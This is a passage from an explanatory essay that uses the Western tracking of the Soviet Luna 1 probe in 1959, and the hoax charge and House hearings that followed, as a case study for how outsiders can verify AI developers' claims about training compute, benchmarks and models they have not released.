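# The Western tracking of Luna 1 and the independent verification of AI developers' claims

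## What it means to check a claim from outside

Early on 3 January 1959, Radio Moscow announced that the Soviet Union had launched a rocket towards the Moon. The United States had tried four times and failed. UPI (1959), the American news agency, passed on the Soviet figures: a final stage of about a ton and a half, a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second, and arrival near the Moon that night, American time. The probe flew past the Moon on 4 January and went into orbit around the Sun. Soviet officials renamed it Luna 1 in 1963.

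Nearly all of this reached the rest of the world through the Soviet government, which kept its failed launches secret and had much prestige at stake. People who did not trust it had to work out how much of the announcement they could confirm without its help. The American writer Lloyd Mallan called the flight a hoax, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Luna 1 Hoax Hoax* recounts.

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now leave outsiders in a similar position. A company announces that it trained a model for a certain sum, or that a model nobody else can use has solved a hard problem, and most of the evidence is on its own computers. Both settings have a developer, who achieves something and announces it, and usually a rival, a competitor that can take its own measurements and has its own interest in the answer.

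### The four parts of a claim

A claimed achievement has four parts, and each can be true or false separately:

- occurrence: did the thing happen at all?
- size: how heavy was the rocket, how much computing did the model need, how high did it score?
- purpose: what did the developer mean it to do?
- method: how did the developer do it, at what cost, and after how many failed attempts?

On 4 January, an American antenna at Goldstone, California, picked up signals from a spacecraft near the Moon, which was good evidence that Luna 1's flight had happened. But nobody could have learned from those signals that its makers had meant it to hit the Moon. It missed by about 4,000 miles (6,400 kilometres), according to NASA's *60 Years Ago*.

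A developer can easily restate a purpose afterwards. The CIA's *Radio Propaganda Report* noted that two days before the launch, Soviet media predicted a rocket "around the moon" in 1959. After the launch they spoke of the Moon's "vicinity", a word that covers both a hit and a near miss. Mission officials may already have known which it would be. RussianSpaceWeb's *Luna-1* describes a memo in which they told the Kremlin they had worked out the rocket's path within two and a half hours of lift-off, about three hours before the first broadcast. But they wrote the memo the next day, so it is weak evidence of what they knew at the time.

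President Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Launching of a Space Probe*, repeated the Soviet description when he congratulated the engineers on a vehicle "designed to pass near the moon". Shapiro (1959), writing from Moscow for UPI, reported that the rocket would miss its original goal because it was moving too fast, and quoted a Soviet academician who conceded the excess speed. So the better account of the rocket's purpose also came from Moscow, not from Western instruments.

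The American military cared most about weight, because a rocket that can send a heavy load to the Moon can also send a heavy warhead to another continent. Soviet engineers said the empty last stage weighed 1,472 kilograms, and the instruments with their container and batteries 361.3 kilograms. Pioneer 3, the American probe launched the month before, weighed 13 pounds, or about 6 kilograms. Tracking could not confirm the Soviet figures, since a coasting body follows the same path whatever its mass.

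Outsiders had very little information about the Soviets' methods. An Associated Press report, reproduced in Papers Past's *Russians To Attempt Flights To Planets*, said that the Soviet account gave no details of the rocket's power and design. Where Soviet engineers did go into detail, they described the plan. Orbital Focus' *The Mission of Luna 1* reproduces a description in which the instrument container detaches from the last stage so that the rocket's metal will not disturb the magnetic readings. But according to RussianSpaceWeb, the container never detached.

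The failed attempts were missing. Drew Ex Machina's *The Dream* (2024), a history of the programme, lists three earlier launches, in September, October and December 1958. Vibration broke up two of the rockets and a turbopump failed in the other. The details stayed secret until the Soviet Union fell. A newspaper reader in January 1959 could therefore count one Soviet success in one attempt, against four American failures in four, when the Soviets had actually made four attempts and the best result was a near miss.

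### Three grades of evidence

Evidence for any part of a claim falls into one of three grades, according to how much of it would still hold if the developer were lying.

Outside measurement is evidence that someone other than the developer gathers with instruments the developer does not control, as when Goldstone received Luna 1's signals. Such a measurement may still depend on information from the party making the claim. Moscow published the probe's radio frequencies straight after the launch, and without them a listener would have had to search a wide band. Using those frequencies does not weaken a positive result, because false ones would have led only to silence. Silence is harder to interpret, because it may mean that there is no probe or it may be a false negative, in which the search misses a probe that is there. The British observatory Jodrell Bank searched for Luna 1 and heard nothing,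 but its director still did not doubt that the probe existed.

In a cooperative check, the developer supplies data or access that outsiders can test without trusting it. In *Jodrell Bank's role in early space tracking activities*, Grahn describes how Moscow turned to this method for its next successful Moon shot, Luna 2, in September 1959. Soviet officials sent the observatory the probe's frequencies and the directions in which to point its telescope. The British astronomers did not have to take these numbers on trust, because they could test them by pointing the telescope and listening.

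A developer can also build something into the achievement for outsiders to observe, though this adds little until an outsider observes it. Luna 1's last stage released a kilogram of sodium vapour about 113,000 kilometres from Earth, partly as a tracking aid. Drew Ex Machina calls the glowing cloud proof that the Soviets were on their way, but that seems too strong a word for what it offered Western doubters. The photographs came from Soviet astronomers, and RussianSpaceWeb reports that bad weather prevented observation at most other sites.

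Soviet planners had considered a signal that would be much harder to deny. The proposed E-4 probe would have set off a nuclear explosion on the Moon for astronomers on Earth to see. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, was not enthusiastic, and the planners doubted that the flash would be visible without an atmosphere. They dropped the idea.

When outsiders can neither measure nor test a claim, they have only the developer's word for it. The claim may well be true, and historians still use the Soviet figures for Luna 1's weight. But in January 1959 a sceptic had no way to tell that those figures were more reliable than the false impression of a flawless record, since both came from the same source. Confirming that the flight took place made the Soviet account more believable in general, but it did not test the claims about size, purpose and method, which people may be tempted to accept once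 the flight is confirmed.

### The rival as a witness

The people best equipped to check a developer's claims are often its competitors. Goldstone's antenna served the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that had built Pioneer 3 and was preparing another probe for the Moon. When JPL's director told Congress that his station had tracked the Soviet rocket, he was conceding that the Soviets had got there first. Courts give weight to an admission that damages the person who makes it, and his testimony deserves weight for the same reason, since a laboratory concerned only with its reputation would have preferred not to detect the rocket.

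Admitting the Soviet success hurt JPL somewhat as a competitor, but it also helped the laboratory's case for public money, because a stronger opponent justifies a larger budget. On the day of the Soviet announcement, Representative Overton Brooks, a senior member of the House Space Committee, told reporters that the American programme "should be pushed to the utmost". In his memoir *Early Lunar Missions*, the JPL engineer Burke (2013) recalls that the laboratory's staff were "jubilant" after Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. They had lost a race, but they now knew that their hopes for space flight would come true. He calls Luna 1 "the real watershed".

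This weakens the testimony more for some parts of the claim than for others. Whether a station received a signal is a narrow question that colleagues can check by examining the recordings. Estimates of a rival's total strength or next moves are far more open to error and wishful thinking.

The "missile gap" is the standard example. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) admits that American intelligence estimates of 1957 to 1960 "grossly overestimated" the Soviet prospects for intercontinental missiles, and that analysts did not correct the error until 1961. The CIA had not published the estimates, but both defenders and critics of the administration cited their conclusions publicly. The agency attributed the crisis largely to the impression that Soviet missile and space successes made on analysts, politicians and the public. This is not evidence that anyone inflated the numbers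 to win money, although Air Force intelligence, whose own service was building missiles, held that the Soviet Union had a very large number of launch sites. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about the intercontinental missiles, which suggests that the American analysts' assumptions caused much of the error.

A rival may also know more than it is willing to publish. Burke recounts that the Soviet Union launched two rockets towards Mars in October 1960 and lost both. American stations intercepted the telemetry, the stream of readings that a rocket radios to its controllers, and learned from it that the loaded upper stages weighed more than thirty tons. Neither government announced the failures. Washington presumably did not want to reveal what its stations could intercept. The CIA's opinion of the Luna 1 flight was also kept secret. The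 agency sent it to a House committee in May 1959 under a "secret" marking (White, 1959, *Transmittal of CIA Opinion Regarding the Soviet Moon Probe Operation*). When it released the covering memo in 2014, it still withheld the two pages that followed. Secret evidence may persuade the officials who see it, but everyone else has to trust the rival instead of the developer.

AI companies are in the same position with one another. They have the chips and the engineers to judge whether a competitor's claim is plausible, but they have reason to play that competitor down to investors. They also have reason to exaggerate a foreign competitor's abilities when speaking to a government that decides on subsidies or export controls.

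### What an AI developer claims

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to produce text, computer code or images. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. For a language model, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly, repeating this over an enormous body of data. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

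The usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The work runs on specialised chips, thousands of them at a time for a large model. No chip keeps up its peak speed throughout, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice is its utilisation. This gives a simple sum:

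training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run uses about 10^24 FLOP. The developer can read the exact figure from its own logs. An outsider who knew the number and type of chips and the length of the run, but only that utilisation was somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent, could estimate the total as between 5 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

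An accurate cost figure for one training run can still give a false impression of how the developer made the model. It normally leaves out salaries, small-scale experiments and abandoned runs. The abandoned runs correspond to the three rockets that the Soviet Union lost in 1958.

People commonly check claims about a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The tasks may be mathematics problems or software faults that the model has to repair. Benchmarks have their own version of the problem with purpose, because a company can in effect choose its target after the flight by trying a model on thirty benchmarks and publishing only the ten best results.

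How far outsiders can repeat such a score depends on what the company has released:

- With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters ("weights" is another word for them), count them, and run the model on their own machines. Downloading them does not reveal how much the training cost.
- Many released models stay on the company's computers, and users send in questions over the internet. Testers can choose their own questions and mark the answers themselves, but they rely on the company to serve them the same model that it advertised.
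- With an unreleased model, outsiders see only what the company chooses to show, such as a score, a finished piece of software or a mathematical proof. Some of those products they can check very thoroughly. They still cannot see how many attempts the model needed, or how much help it had.

### Who acts on the answer

Investors value AI companies, and decide how many data centres to fund, partly from what developers report about training costs and model abilities. If a developer reports that a strong model needs only a tenth of the computing people had assumed, plans for chips and power stations may change long before anyone has checked the figure. Competitors use the same reports to decide whether to copy a method, match a budget or bring forward a release, much as JPL made lunar and planetary exploration its central goal around the time of Luna 1.

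The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on the developer of such a model. The developer calculates the compute itself and notifies the European Commission. A developer near the threshold has a reason to undercount, and an outside estimate that is uncertain by a factor of two or three may not show whether the model has passed it.

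## Luna 1: what Goldstone heard and Jodrell Bank did not

Luna 1 lifted off from Tyuratam, the Soviet launch site in Kazakhstan, at 16:41 Universal Time (UT, the time at Greenwich) on Friday 2 January 1959, which was 19:41 in Moscow and 8:41 am in California. The probe transmitted for about 62 hours. Goldstone and Jodrell Bank, the two Western stations that matter most here, could not listen for much of that time because the Earth was in the way.

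### The flight

RussianSpaceWeb gives a fairly full timetable, based partly on memos that Soviet officials sent to the Kremlin during the flight. The table shows these times in Universal Time. The hour of the first broadcast comes from UPI, and the distance at the time of the pass is calculated from the Moon's orbit.

| Time (UT) | Hours after launch | Distance from Earth | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
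| 2 January, 16:41 | 0 | 0 | Launch |
| 2 January, 16:54 | 0.2 | 1,290 km | Last stage shuts down over Siberia |
| 2 January, 22:15 | 5.6 | not reported | First Radio Moscow broadcast |
| 3 January, 00:56 | 8.2 | 113,000 km | Release of the sodium cloud |
| 3 January, 08:00 | 15.3 | 200,000 km | Over the Atlantic |
| 4 January, 02:52 | 34.2 | about 370,000 km | Passes about 6,000 km from the Moon |
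| 5 January, about 07:00 | 62.3 | 597,000 km | Last signal |

The Soviet announcement listed frequencies near 20 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second) and one at 183.6 MHz. Signals near 20 MHz are short-wave radio, which the upper atmosphere can bend back to the ground thousands of kilometres away. UPI reported that people at scattered points around the world had picked up a sound like a telephone dial tone. If they heard it on short wave, a transmitter in Siberia could have produced it. A signal at 183.6 MHz normally goes straight through the upper atmosphere, so steady reception at a distant station is good evidence that the source is above that station's horizon.

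Newspapers were not a reliable source for these numbers. UPI printed one of the short-wave frequencies as 19,907, apparently a misprint for 19.997 MHz, which would have put a listener 90 kilohertz (kHz) away from the signal. In the same report, UPI said the last stage should be visible over Siberia, China and India at 3 p.m. Moscow time, when the rocket was actually over South America. 3 a.m. would fit its path much better, though nobody could have seen it with the naked eye at either hour.

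The Soviet controllers also had trouble. According to RussianSpaceWeb, officers at Tyuratam began to celebrate when they saw the probe's signal on their monitors, but then found that they had no reading from the instrument that measured the rocket's velocity. They guessed that part of the transmitter had failed. The transmitter could still serve as a radio beacon. An outside station needs only a beacon to track a probe, because it can measure the signal's direction and frequency without reading any data in it.

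### The sodium cloud

The astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had proposed a way to follow the rocket other than by radio, and he explained it in *Pravda* on 18 January. *Information on Soviet Bloc International Geophysical Cooperation* (1959), a weekly U.S. Department of Commerce digest of Soviet publications, summarizes his article in English.

The rocket was hard to see because it was so faint. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a larger number means a fainter object and five steps mean a factor of 100. A person with good eyesight can see stars down to about the sixth magnitude on a moonless night. Shklovsky estimated that the rocket, at 100,000 kilometres, was fainter than the fourteenth magnitude, or at least 1,600 times too faint for the naked eye. Only the largest telescopes could have found it, and they see a very small patch of sky at a time. J. Allen Hynek of the Smithsonian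 Astrophysical Observatory in Massachusetts gave the same reason for not tracking the rocket, as The Harvard Crimson reported on 5 January.

Sodium vapour scatters sunlight strongly at one yellow-orange wavelength, 0.589 microns. Shklovsky calculated that one kilogram of it at that distance would appear at about sixth magnitude. A filter that passes only this colour darkens the background sky but hardly dims the cloud, which was useful with the Moon nearby. On the rocket, a timer lit a charge of thermite, which vaporised the sodium within a fraction of a second. Shklovsky gave the cloud's size as 100 kilometres. According to Drew Ex Machina, it grew to 650 kilometres in five minutes before it faded. At that size, it would have looked about two-thirds as wide as the Moon.

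Drew Ex Machina also writes that the cloud was visible from most of the Eastern Hemisphere, but the area was smaller. At 00:56 UT the rocket was above the Indian Ocean. It had not yet risen in western Europe, and it was below the horizon across nearly all of North America. In China and south-east Asia it was above the horizon, but the Sun was up or nearly up. The rocket was in a dark sky only over a strip running roughly from eastern Europe and East Africa to Central Asia and western India. Shklovsky named Central Asia, the Caucasus and Crimea, all in the Soviet Union, as the best places to watch from.

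The official launch statement had told observers to look near the constellation Virgo, so an astronomer in Tehran or Bombay could in principle have checked. But the first broadcast came less than three hours before the release, in the middle of the night, and the cloud would last two to five minutes.

M. N. Gnevyshev, head of a mountain observatory near Kislovodsk in the Caucasus, took the photograph in *Pravda*. It could do little to convince a doubter, because the filter that made the cloud stand out also removed the faint stars around it, and without them a reader could not work out where in the sky the camera was pointing. Gnevyshev's colleagues found the position from special reference marks. Shklovsky wrote that the photographs would help them plot the rocket's path more precisely, but RussianSpaceWeb reports that the cloud was a poor tracking aid.

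### Waiting for the Earth to turn

A satellite in a low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so a tracking station may see it several times a day for a few minutes each time. After the first few hours, a probe on its way to the Moon is climbing almost straight outwards, and its direction among the stars hardly changes. It rises in the east and sets in the west once a day, as the Moon does, because the Earth is turning underneath it at 15 degrees an hour.

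Luna 1 first moved rapidly eastwards over the ground, leaving Soviet territory about 22 minutes after launch and crossing the Aleutian Islands and Hawaii. As it climbed, its eastward motion around the Earth slowed, and after about two hours the Earth's rotation overtook it. The point below the rocket then drifted westwards over New Guinea, Sumatra, the Indian Ocean and Africa. According to RussianSpaceWeb, this gave Soviet controllers 12 hours of listening followed by 12 hours of silence. Northern stations in fact had somewhat less listening time, because the probe was south of the equator for most of the flight.

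A station can see a distant probe when the station lies within about 90 degrees, measured around the globe, of the point directly below the probe. The table applies this rule to the two Western stations. Its times are calculated from the Moon's position and the rocket's reported path, not taken from a station log, and are accurate to about half an hour. The same calculation places the rocket over the Indian Ocean at the sodium release and over the Atlantic at 08:00 on 3 January, which agrees with the Soviet memos.

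| Date | Above the horizon at Jodrell Bank (UT) | Above the horizon at Goldstone (UT) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | not at all | 17:00 to 20:00 |
| 3 January | 02:00 to 12:30 | 09:30 to 20:30 |
| 4 January | 02:30 to 12:30 | 09:30 to 20:30 |
| 5 January | from 02:30; signal ended about 07:00 | not before the signal ended |

Goldstone's first chance to track the rocket came within half an hour of the launch, on a Friday morning in California, and lasted about three hours. Nobody there could have used it, because the rocket had set two hours before Radio Moscow announced the launch. That left two windows of about eleven hours each, one on Saturday and one on Sunday.

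Neither of them included the pass by the Moon. According to Drew Ex Machina, the Soviet planners chose a flight of about a day and a half so that the probe would be in view of their own stations when it arrived. At 02:52 UT on 4 January, the Moon was over the Indian Ocean, on the far side of the Earth from Goldstone. In England, it had risen only about a quarter of an hour earlier. American engineers had to wait nearly seven hours before they could point an antenna at the probe.

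### The search at Jodrell Bank

Jodrell Bank had the largest instrument available, a steerable dish 76 metres across, and had shown it could follow a space probe. Grahn found in the observatory's archives that its staff picked up the American probe Pioneer 1 ten minutes after launch in October 1958, and Pioneer 4 thirteen minutes after launch in March 1959. For those flights they knew the frequencies in advance and had receiving equipment that the Americans had supplied. For Luna 1 they had very little help from Moscow beyond the public announcement.

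Jodrell Bank searched a band around 183.6 MHz during the night of 3 to 4 January, when the probe was due near the Moon, but detected no signal. This false negative could have had several causes.

One is that they pointed the telescope slightly wrong. A dish receives well only from a narrow cone of sky, its beam. The width of the beam depends on the wavelength of the signal and the diameter of the dish:

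beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ diameter

At 183.6 MHz the wavelength is 1.63 metres, which gives a 76-metre dish a beam about 1.5 degrees wide, three times the apparent width of the Moon. The edge of the beam is conventionally the point where the signal falls to half its full strength, 0.75 degrees from the centre.

At its closest approach, the probe was about 7,700 kilometres from the Moon's centre, an angle of up to 1.2 degrees when seen from 370,000 kilometres away. If the astronomers had aimed at the middle of the Moon, the signal would have arrived at roughly a sixth of its full strength. Bernard Lovell, the observatory's director, later told the House committee in a telegram that the beam was wide enough to cover the probe's position. Judging by the formula, that was less certain than he suggested, unless he aimed at a predicted position or scanned around the Moon. The angle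 was probably also shrinking, because the probe had crossed the Moon's path ahead of the Moon. The Moon moves eastwards by about 0.6 degrees an hour, so it would soon have drawn level with the probe in the sky.

The Moon's height may also have mattered. When Luna 1 passed, the Moon was only about two degrees above the horizon at Jodrell Bank, low enough for hills, buildings and ground noise to interfere. Moscow had announced the pass for 04:00 UT, about an hour after it actually happened, and by then the Moon had climbed to about ten degrees. A search from moonrise through the announced hour would have had reasonable conditions for most of its length.

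Lovell's own explanation was that the probe had not been transmitting continuously, at least on that frequency. Drew Ex Machina supports this, reporting that the designers had the probe send its data at set intervals to stretch its batteries to about 60 hours. Engineers at Jodrell Bank had no schedule for these transmissions and were used to American probes that transmitted all the time. If they listened between transmissions, a larger dish or better aim would not have helped.

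This is the most likely explanation, but silence during the pass would have been odd. That was the most important time for the probe's measurements of the Moon, and Soviet stations had the Moon in view. Perhaps the probe was transmitting on the short-wave frequencies instead. That would be consistent with Lovell's conclusion, which covered only the frequency he had searched.

### The reception at Goldstone

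Goldstone was much newer. JPL's engineers had finished it only in November 1958, according to *Project Ranger* (Hall, 1971), the laboratory's chronology of its early lunar work. In December they used it to track Pioneer 3 out to 102,000 kilometres. Luna 1 was more than four times as far away when they heard it.

The station was also built for a different frequency. NASA explains that the designers of the American probes chose 960 MHz to suit the existing 26-metre antenna. The staff came in over the weekend to look for Luna 1. To hear a signal at 183.6 MHz, they would have had to fit a different receiver and a different feed (the small antenna at the focus that collects what the dish reflects). This work may be why the known reception dates from the second full window rather than the first.

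JPL's director, William Pickering, later testified that Goldstone detected a craft moving away from the Moon on 4 January. Smithsonian magazine quotes his testimony from the House committee's report. A history written decades later puts the reception about eight hours after the probe passed the Moon, at a distance of 450,000 kilometres. Those figures fit the geometry well. Eight hours after the pass was 10:52 UT, a little over an hour after the probe rose in California, and at its average speed it would have been about 440,000 kilometres away by then.

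The two stations' results also do not conflict, because they come from different times. Jodrell Bank heard nothing during the night hours around the pass, and Goldstone detected the signal later that morning. If the probe transmitted in sessions, Goldstone could easily have heard it after Jodrell Bank had missed it a few hours earlier. A joint observation was possible from about 09:30 until 12:30 UT, when the probe was above both horizons.

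JPL's technical record of the reception is thin. Hall's chronology has an entry for Luna 1 but gives no time, bandwidth, direction or measured frequency for Goldstone's signal. It does give a miss distance of 3,728 miles, but this is almost certainly a round Soviet figure that someone converted, because it equals 6,000 kilometres to the nearest mile. Hall cites the House committee's report for the flight. The best outside measurement of Luna 1 is therefore documented by a statement from the head of the laboratory that took it, and readers cannot check his statement against the readings.

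### What such a signal can prove

We can still work out what Goldstone's engineers could have learned and how hard it would have been to deceive them. They could measure the signal's direction and frequency, and how the frequency changed.

The last of these depends on the Doppler shift, the change in a received frequency caused by the sender's motion towards or away from the receiver. A siren drops in pitch as it passes for the same reason. For speeds far below that of light:

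shift = transmitted frequency × speed of separation ÷ speed of light

At 183.6 MHz, the received frequency falls by about 612 hertz (Hz) for each kilometre per second at which the transmitter recedes. Luna 1 averaged 2.2 kilometres per second between passing the Moon and sending its last signal, covering 227,000 kilometres in 28 hours. Goldstone should therefore have received the signal roughly 1,400 Hz below the transmitted frequency.

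The Earth's rotation also affects the Doppler shift. At Goldstone's latitude the ground moves eastwards at 0.38 kilometres per second, so the station moves towards the probe as it rises in the east and away from it as it sets. The shift should have grown from about 1,150 Hz at rising to about 1,600 Hz at setting.

This slow change is more useful than the size of the shift. Moscow had given the frequency to one decimal place, as 183.6 MHz, so the true value might have been up to 50 kHz higher or lower. An error of 50 kHz would change the calculated speed by 82 kilometres per second, far more than any speed in question. A listener with only the published figure could not have calculated the probe's speed from a single reading. But by following the signal for several hours, he could have seen its frequency fall by the expected few hundred hertz, provided the transmitter was stable. A transmitter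 drift of one part in a million would have moved the frequency by 184 Hz.

Goldstone measured the signal's direction less precisely. The beam formula gives a 26-metre dish a beam 4.4 degrees wide at 183.6 MHz, five times wider than at 960 MHz, the frequency for which the station was designed. At 440,000 kilometres, that beam would be 34,000 kilometres across. Goldstone could tell that the signal came from the general region of the Moon, but it could not confirm a miss distance of 6,000 kilometres. It could probably distinguish the probe from the Moon, because in the eight hours after the pass the Moon had moved about five degrees along its orbit and the probe had not moved with it.

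Someone faking the signal could have put the transmitter in one of a few places. The table compares what Goldstone would have observed in each case.

| Source of a signal at 183.6 MHz | Direction | Doppler shift |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter on the ground | fixed, at or near the horizon | none |
| Satellite in low orbit | crosses the sky in minutes | from about 4 kHz high to 4 kHz low within those minutes |
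| Signal bounced off the Moon | exactly that of the Moon | less than 0.5 kHz |
| Probe travelling outwards | moves with the stars, rising and setting once a day | about 1.2 kHz low at rising, 1.6 kHz low at setting |

A faker could change the frequency of a ground transmitter to imitate a receding probe, but could not make the signal rise and set with the stars. A signal bounced off the Moon would have been more convincing, and astronomers at Jodrell Bank had already bounced radar signals off it. The faker could also have adjusted the frequency of the bounced signal to suit Goldstone, but the adjustment would have been wrong for a station at another latitude or longitude, because the Earth's rotation affects the received frequency differently at each place. The signal would also have followed the Moon across the sky instead of lagging behind it.

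Sending a transmitter past the Moon was the simplest way to produce the right direction and Doppler shift at every station. This was most of what the Soviet Union claimed to have done, but the tracking did not confirm the probe's weight or instruments.

### How much depended on the announced frequency

Goldstone's engineers would probably not have found Luna 1 if Moscow had kept its frequencies secret. Grahn reports that when Jodrell Bank listened for the next Soviet probe on 183.6 MHz in September 1959, its receiver covered 5 kHz at a time. A station with the same bandwidth, listening for ten seconds at each setting, would need 20 settings, or a little over three minutes, to cover the uncertainty in the published figure of 183.6 MHz. Searching everything from 20 to 1,000 MHz would take 196,000 settings, or about three weeks. Luna 1's batteries lasted less than three days, and the probe was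 above the horizon for less than half of that time and may have been silent for much of the rest. The staff would also have had to keep changing the antenna feed during the search.

The announcement also connected the signal with the Soviet Union. Without it, anyone who detected a transmitter receding from the Moon would have had to infer who owned it. Moscow had published the frequency more than a day before Goldstone received the signal, so nobody could say that Soviet officials had picked the number to match a signal that someone else had found.

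The United States was less open about its own probes. In November 1958 Olof Rydbeck, head of the Onsala observatory in Sweden, asked Jodrell Bank for the frequency and position of the next American Moon probe so that he could listen too. Grahn found Lovell's reply in the archive. Lovell wrote that he could not answer without permission from the American authorities. Letters from radio amateurs asking the same question are marked "no reply".

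## The hoax charge and the House hearings of 1959

Lloyd Mallan made his accusation in "The Big Red Lie", an article in the 11 April 1959 issue of the American magazine *True*. Smithsonian magazine quotes its boldest statements: "Lunik does not exist and never did", and "the Russians do not have any ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles). Lunik was the Western press's name for Luna 1. Mallan also thought the West had greatly exaggerated the strength of the Soviet air force. He published a book-length version, *Russia and the Big Red Lie*, the same year.

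If Mallan was right, the United States was spending heavily to catch up with a Soviet Union that was not ahead. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics, which newspapers called the House Space Committee, opened hearings a month later.

### Mallan's case

Mallan had toured the Soviet Union from April to June 1958, travelling as far as Yerevan and Alma-Ata and interviewing many senior scientists on the record. The website Fourmilab summarises his findings in a sympathetic review of the book. Most of the equipment he saw was about ten years behind Western equipment, and some was an obvious copy. He never saw the new jet airliners he had heard about. Soviet newspapers had quoted some of the scientists predicting great feats in the near future, but when he asked them in person, they often said this was only theory and that nobody was working on it.

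His argument was stronger than its later reputation suggests. A careful sceptic in April 1959 could have put it like this:

- The Soviet government had a great deal to gain from a flight past the Moon, and it controlled nearly all the information about this one.
- A visitor who had talked to leading Soviet scientists only months earlier had found no sign that they could do it.
- Moscow had named the probe's frequency. The largest steerable radio telescope in the world had listened on that frequency on the right night and heard nothing.
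- Newspapers had reported receptions elsewhere, but nobody had shown that these signals came from space and not from a short-wave transmitter on the ground.

Bernard Lovell, the director of Jodrell Bank, had already said much of this in public. In *Did Russia's Moon Rocket Really Do It?*, Fairley put ten questions to him in March, while the telescope was tracking the American probe Pioneer 4. Fairley wrote in his introduction that no Western scientist had seen the Soviet probe or heard its signal. Lovell said that, as far as he knew, nobody outside Russia had evidence that could settle whether the claim was correct. He called his failure to hear the probe "puzzling", because the telescope could have detected a very small transmitter at that distance. He had asked the Russians for an explanation.

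Lovell had also visited the Soviet Union in 1958 and seen only simple tracking equipment there. His hosts told him that they left radio tracking to amateurs. He was inclined to believe them, partly because a recent Russian book had taken its figures on the motion of Sputnik 1 from Cambridge University.

But Lovell did not conclude that the probe was a hoax. He pointed out that a few hours of measurements after launch are enough to work out such a probe's path, so the Soviets could have known where it was going without a giant antenna. He also suggested that controllers in Russia might have been switching the probe's radio beacon on and off.

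Lovell gave this interview two months after Goldstone received the signal. It is odd that he knew of no Western evidence, because Jodrell Bank was helping JPL track Pioneer 4 at the time. He may not have heard about the reception, or he may have thought it did not settle the matter. Mallan was wrong to claim that no Westerner had heard Luna 1, but Lovell, the best-known tracking expert in the West, had given newspaper readers much the same impression a month earlier.

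### The open hearings

*Soviet space technology* (1959), the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' printed record, covers hearings from 11 to 29 May, including closed sessions on the 12th and 14th. The full committee, chaired by Overton Brooks, shared the work with a Special Subcommittee on Lunik Probe under Representative Victor Anfuso of New York.

Lovell did not travel to Washington. His telegram to the committee, dated 8 May and quoted at length by Grahn, gave Jodrell Bank's result and his explanation that the probe had not been transmitting continuously. He ruled out tracking errors and said the telescope had been in much the same condition as when it followed a Pioneer probe out to 400,000 miles (about 640,000 kilometres). He also stressed that "we do not disbelieve" in the probe's existence.

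The comparison with Pioneer showed that the telescope could follow a distant probe, though on another frequency and with American receiving equipment. No test of the telescope could show whether the Soviet transmitter was switched on. Lovell had reached his explanation by ruling out the alternatives. He never confirmed it, and in a 2007 Web of Stories interview, *The Russians succeed in sending a rocket to the Moon*, he said he still did not know why the search had failed.

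William Pickering, JPL's director, gave the main evidence against the hoax charge. He told the committee that the signals picked up in January were certainly from Lunik, and he scoffed at the phrase "big red lie", according to a UPI summary printed on 12 May in the La Grande Evening Observer (1959), an Oregon newspaper. The committee's report, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, recorded that "there was no doubt in his mind" about what Goldstone had tracked. None of the other expert witnesses doubted it either.

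Members questioned Mallan too, partly about his politics. The Volunteer's *Who Was Lloyd Mallan?* (2023) quotes some of the exchange. Mallan had gone to Spain in 1937, during the civil war, and like other American volunteers he had got his passport by saying he was going to France. One congressman asked whether he thought the authorities would have refused him if he had admitted he meant to fight. Mallan answered that he had not wanted to fight: "I wanted to go as a radio technician." He had been a radio operator in the Naval Reserve. In Spain he became a machine gunner before transferring to radio communications. He then tried to leave as a stowaway on a British freighter, but the crew handed him over and he spent three months in a Barcelona prison.

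Mallan told the committee that he had never been a Communist. According to The Volunteer, he had joined the Communist Party in 1932, and a Moscow archive holds a file on him. This matters for the parts of his case that depended on his own word, such as what Soviet scientists had told him in private, but not for his argument about the missing signals, which anyone could test by asking the tracking stations.

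### May or August

The printed record and the newspaper report both show that the hearings took place in May, though Smithsonian magazine says the committee heard this evidence in August. The magazine was quoting from a committee report, so August may be when that report or the printed hearings came out.

The committee's numbering of its publications partly supports this. The hearings on Luna 1 are No. 46. No. 26 is *Space propulsion* (1959), a report dated 6 August, and No. 34 is *Progress of Atlas and Polaris missiles* (1959), which contains hearings held on 28 and 29 July. If the committee numbered its papers roughly in the order it issued them, No. 46 appeared in August at the earliest. Most people outside the hearing room would then have had only newspaper summaries of the testimony for at least two months.

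| Date in 1959 | Event | Open to the public at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Issue of *True* with Mallan's article | yes |
| 8 May | Lovell's telegram to the committee | not known |
| 11 May | Hearings begin | yes |
| 11 or 12 May | Pickering testifies about Goldstone | yes |
| 12 and 14 May | Closed sessions | no |
| 27 May | CIA officer forwards a secret statement on the flight | no |
| 28 May | Planned start of Anfuso's subcommittee hearings | yes |
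| 29 May | Hearings end | yes |
| 5 June | CIA briefs members of the committee | no |

### The CIA's evidence

During the open hearings, the committee's staff also asked the CIA for help. Warner (1959), the agency's legislative counsel, noted in *Journal Office of Legislative Counsel* a conversation on 21 May with Spencer Beresford, a lawyer on the committee's staff. Beresford told him that Anfuso's subcommittee would examine only the lunar shot, not the background. Anfuso wanted a two- or three-page paper comparing Soviet and American space technology, so that members could better judge what they heard about the flight.

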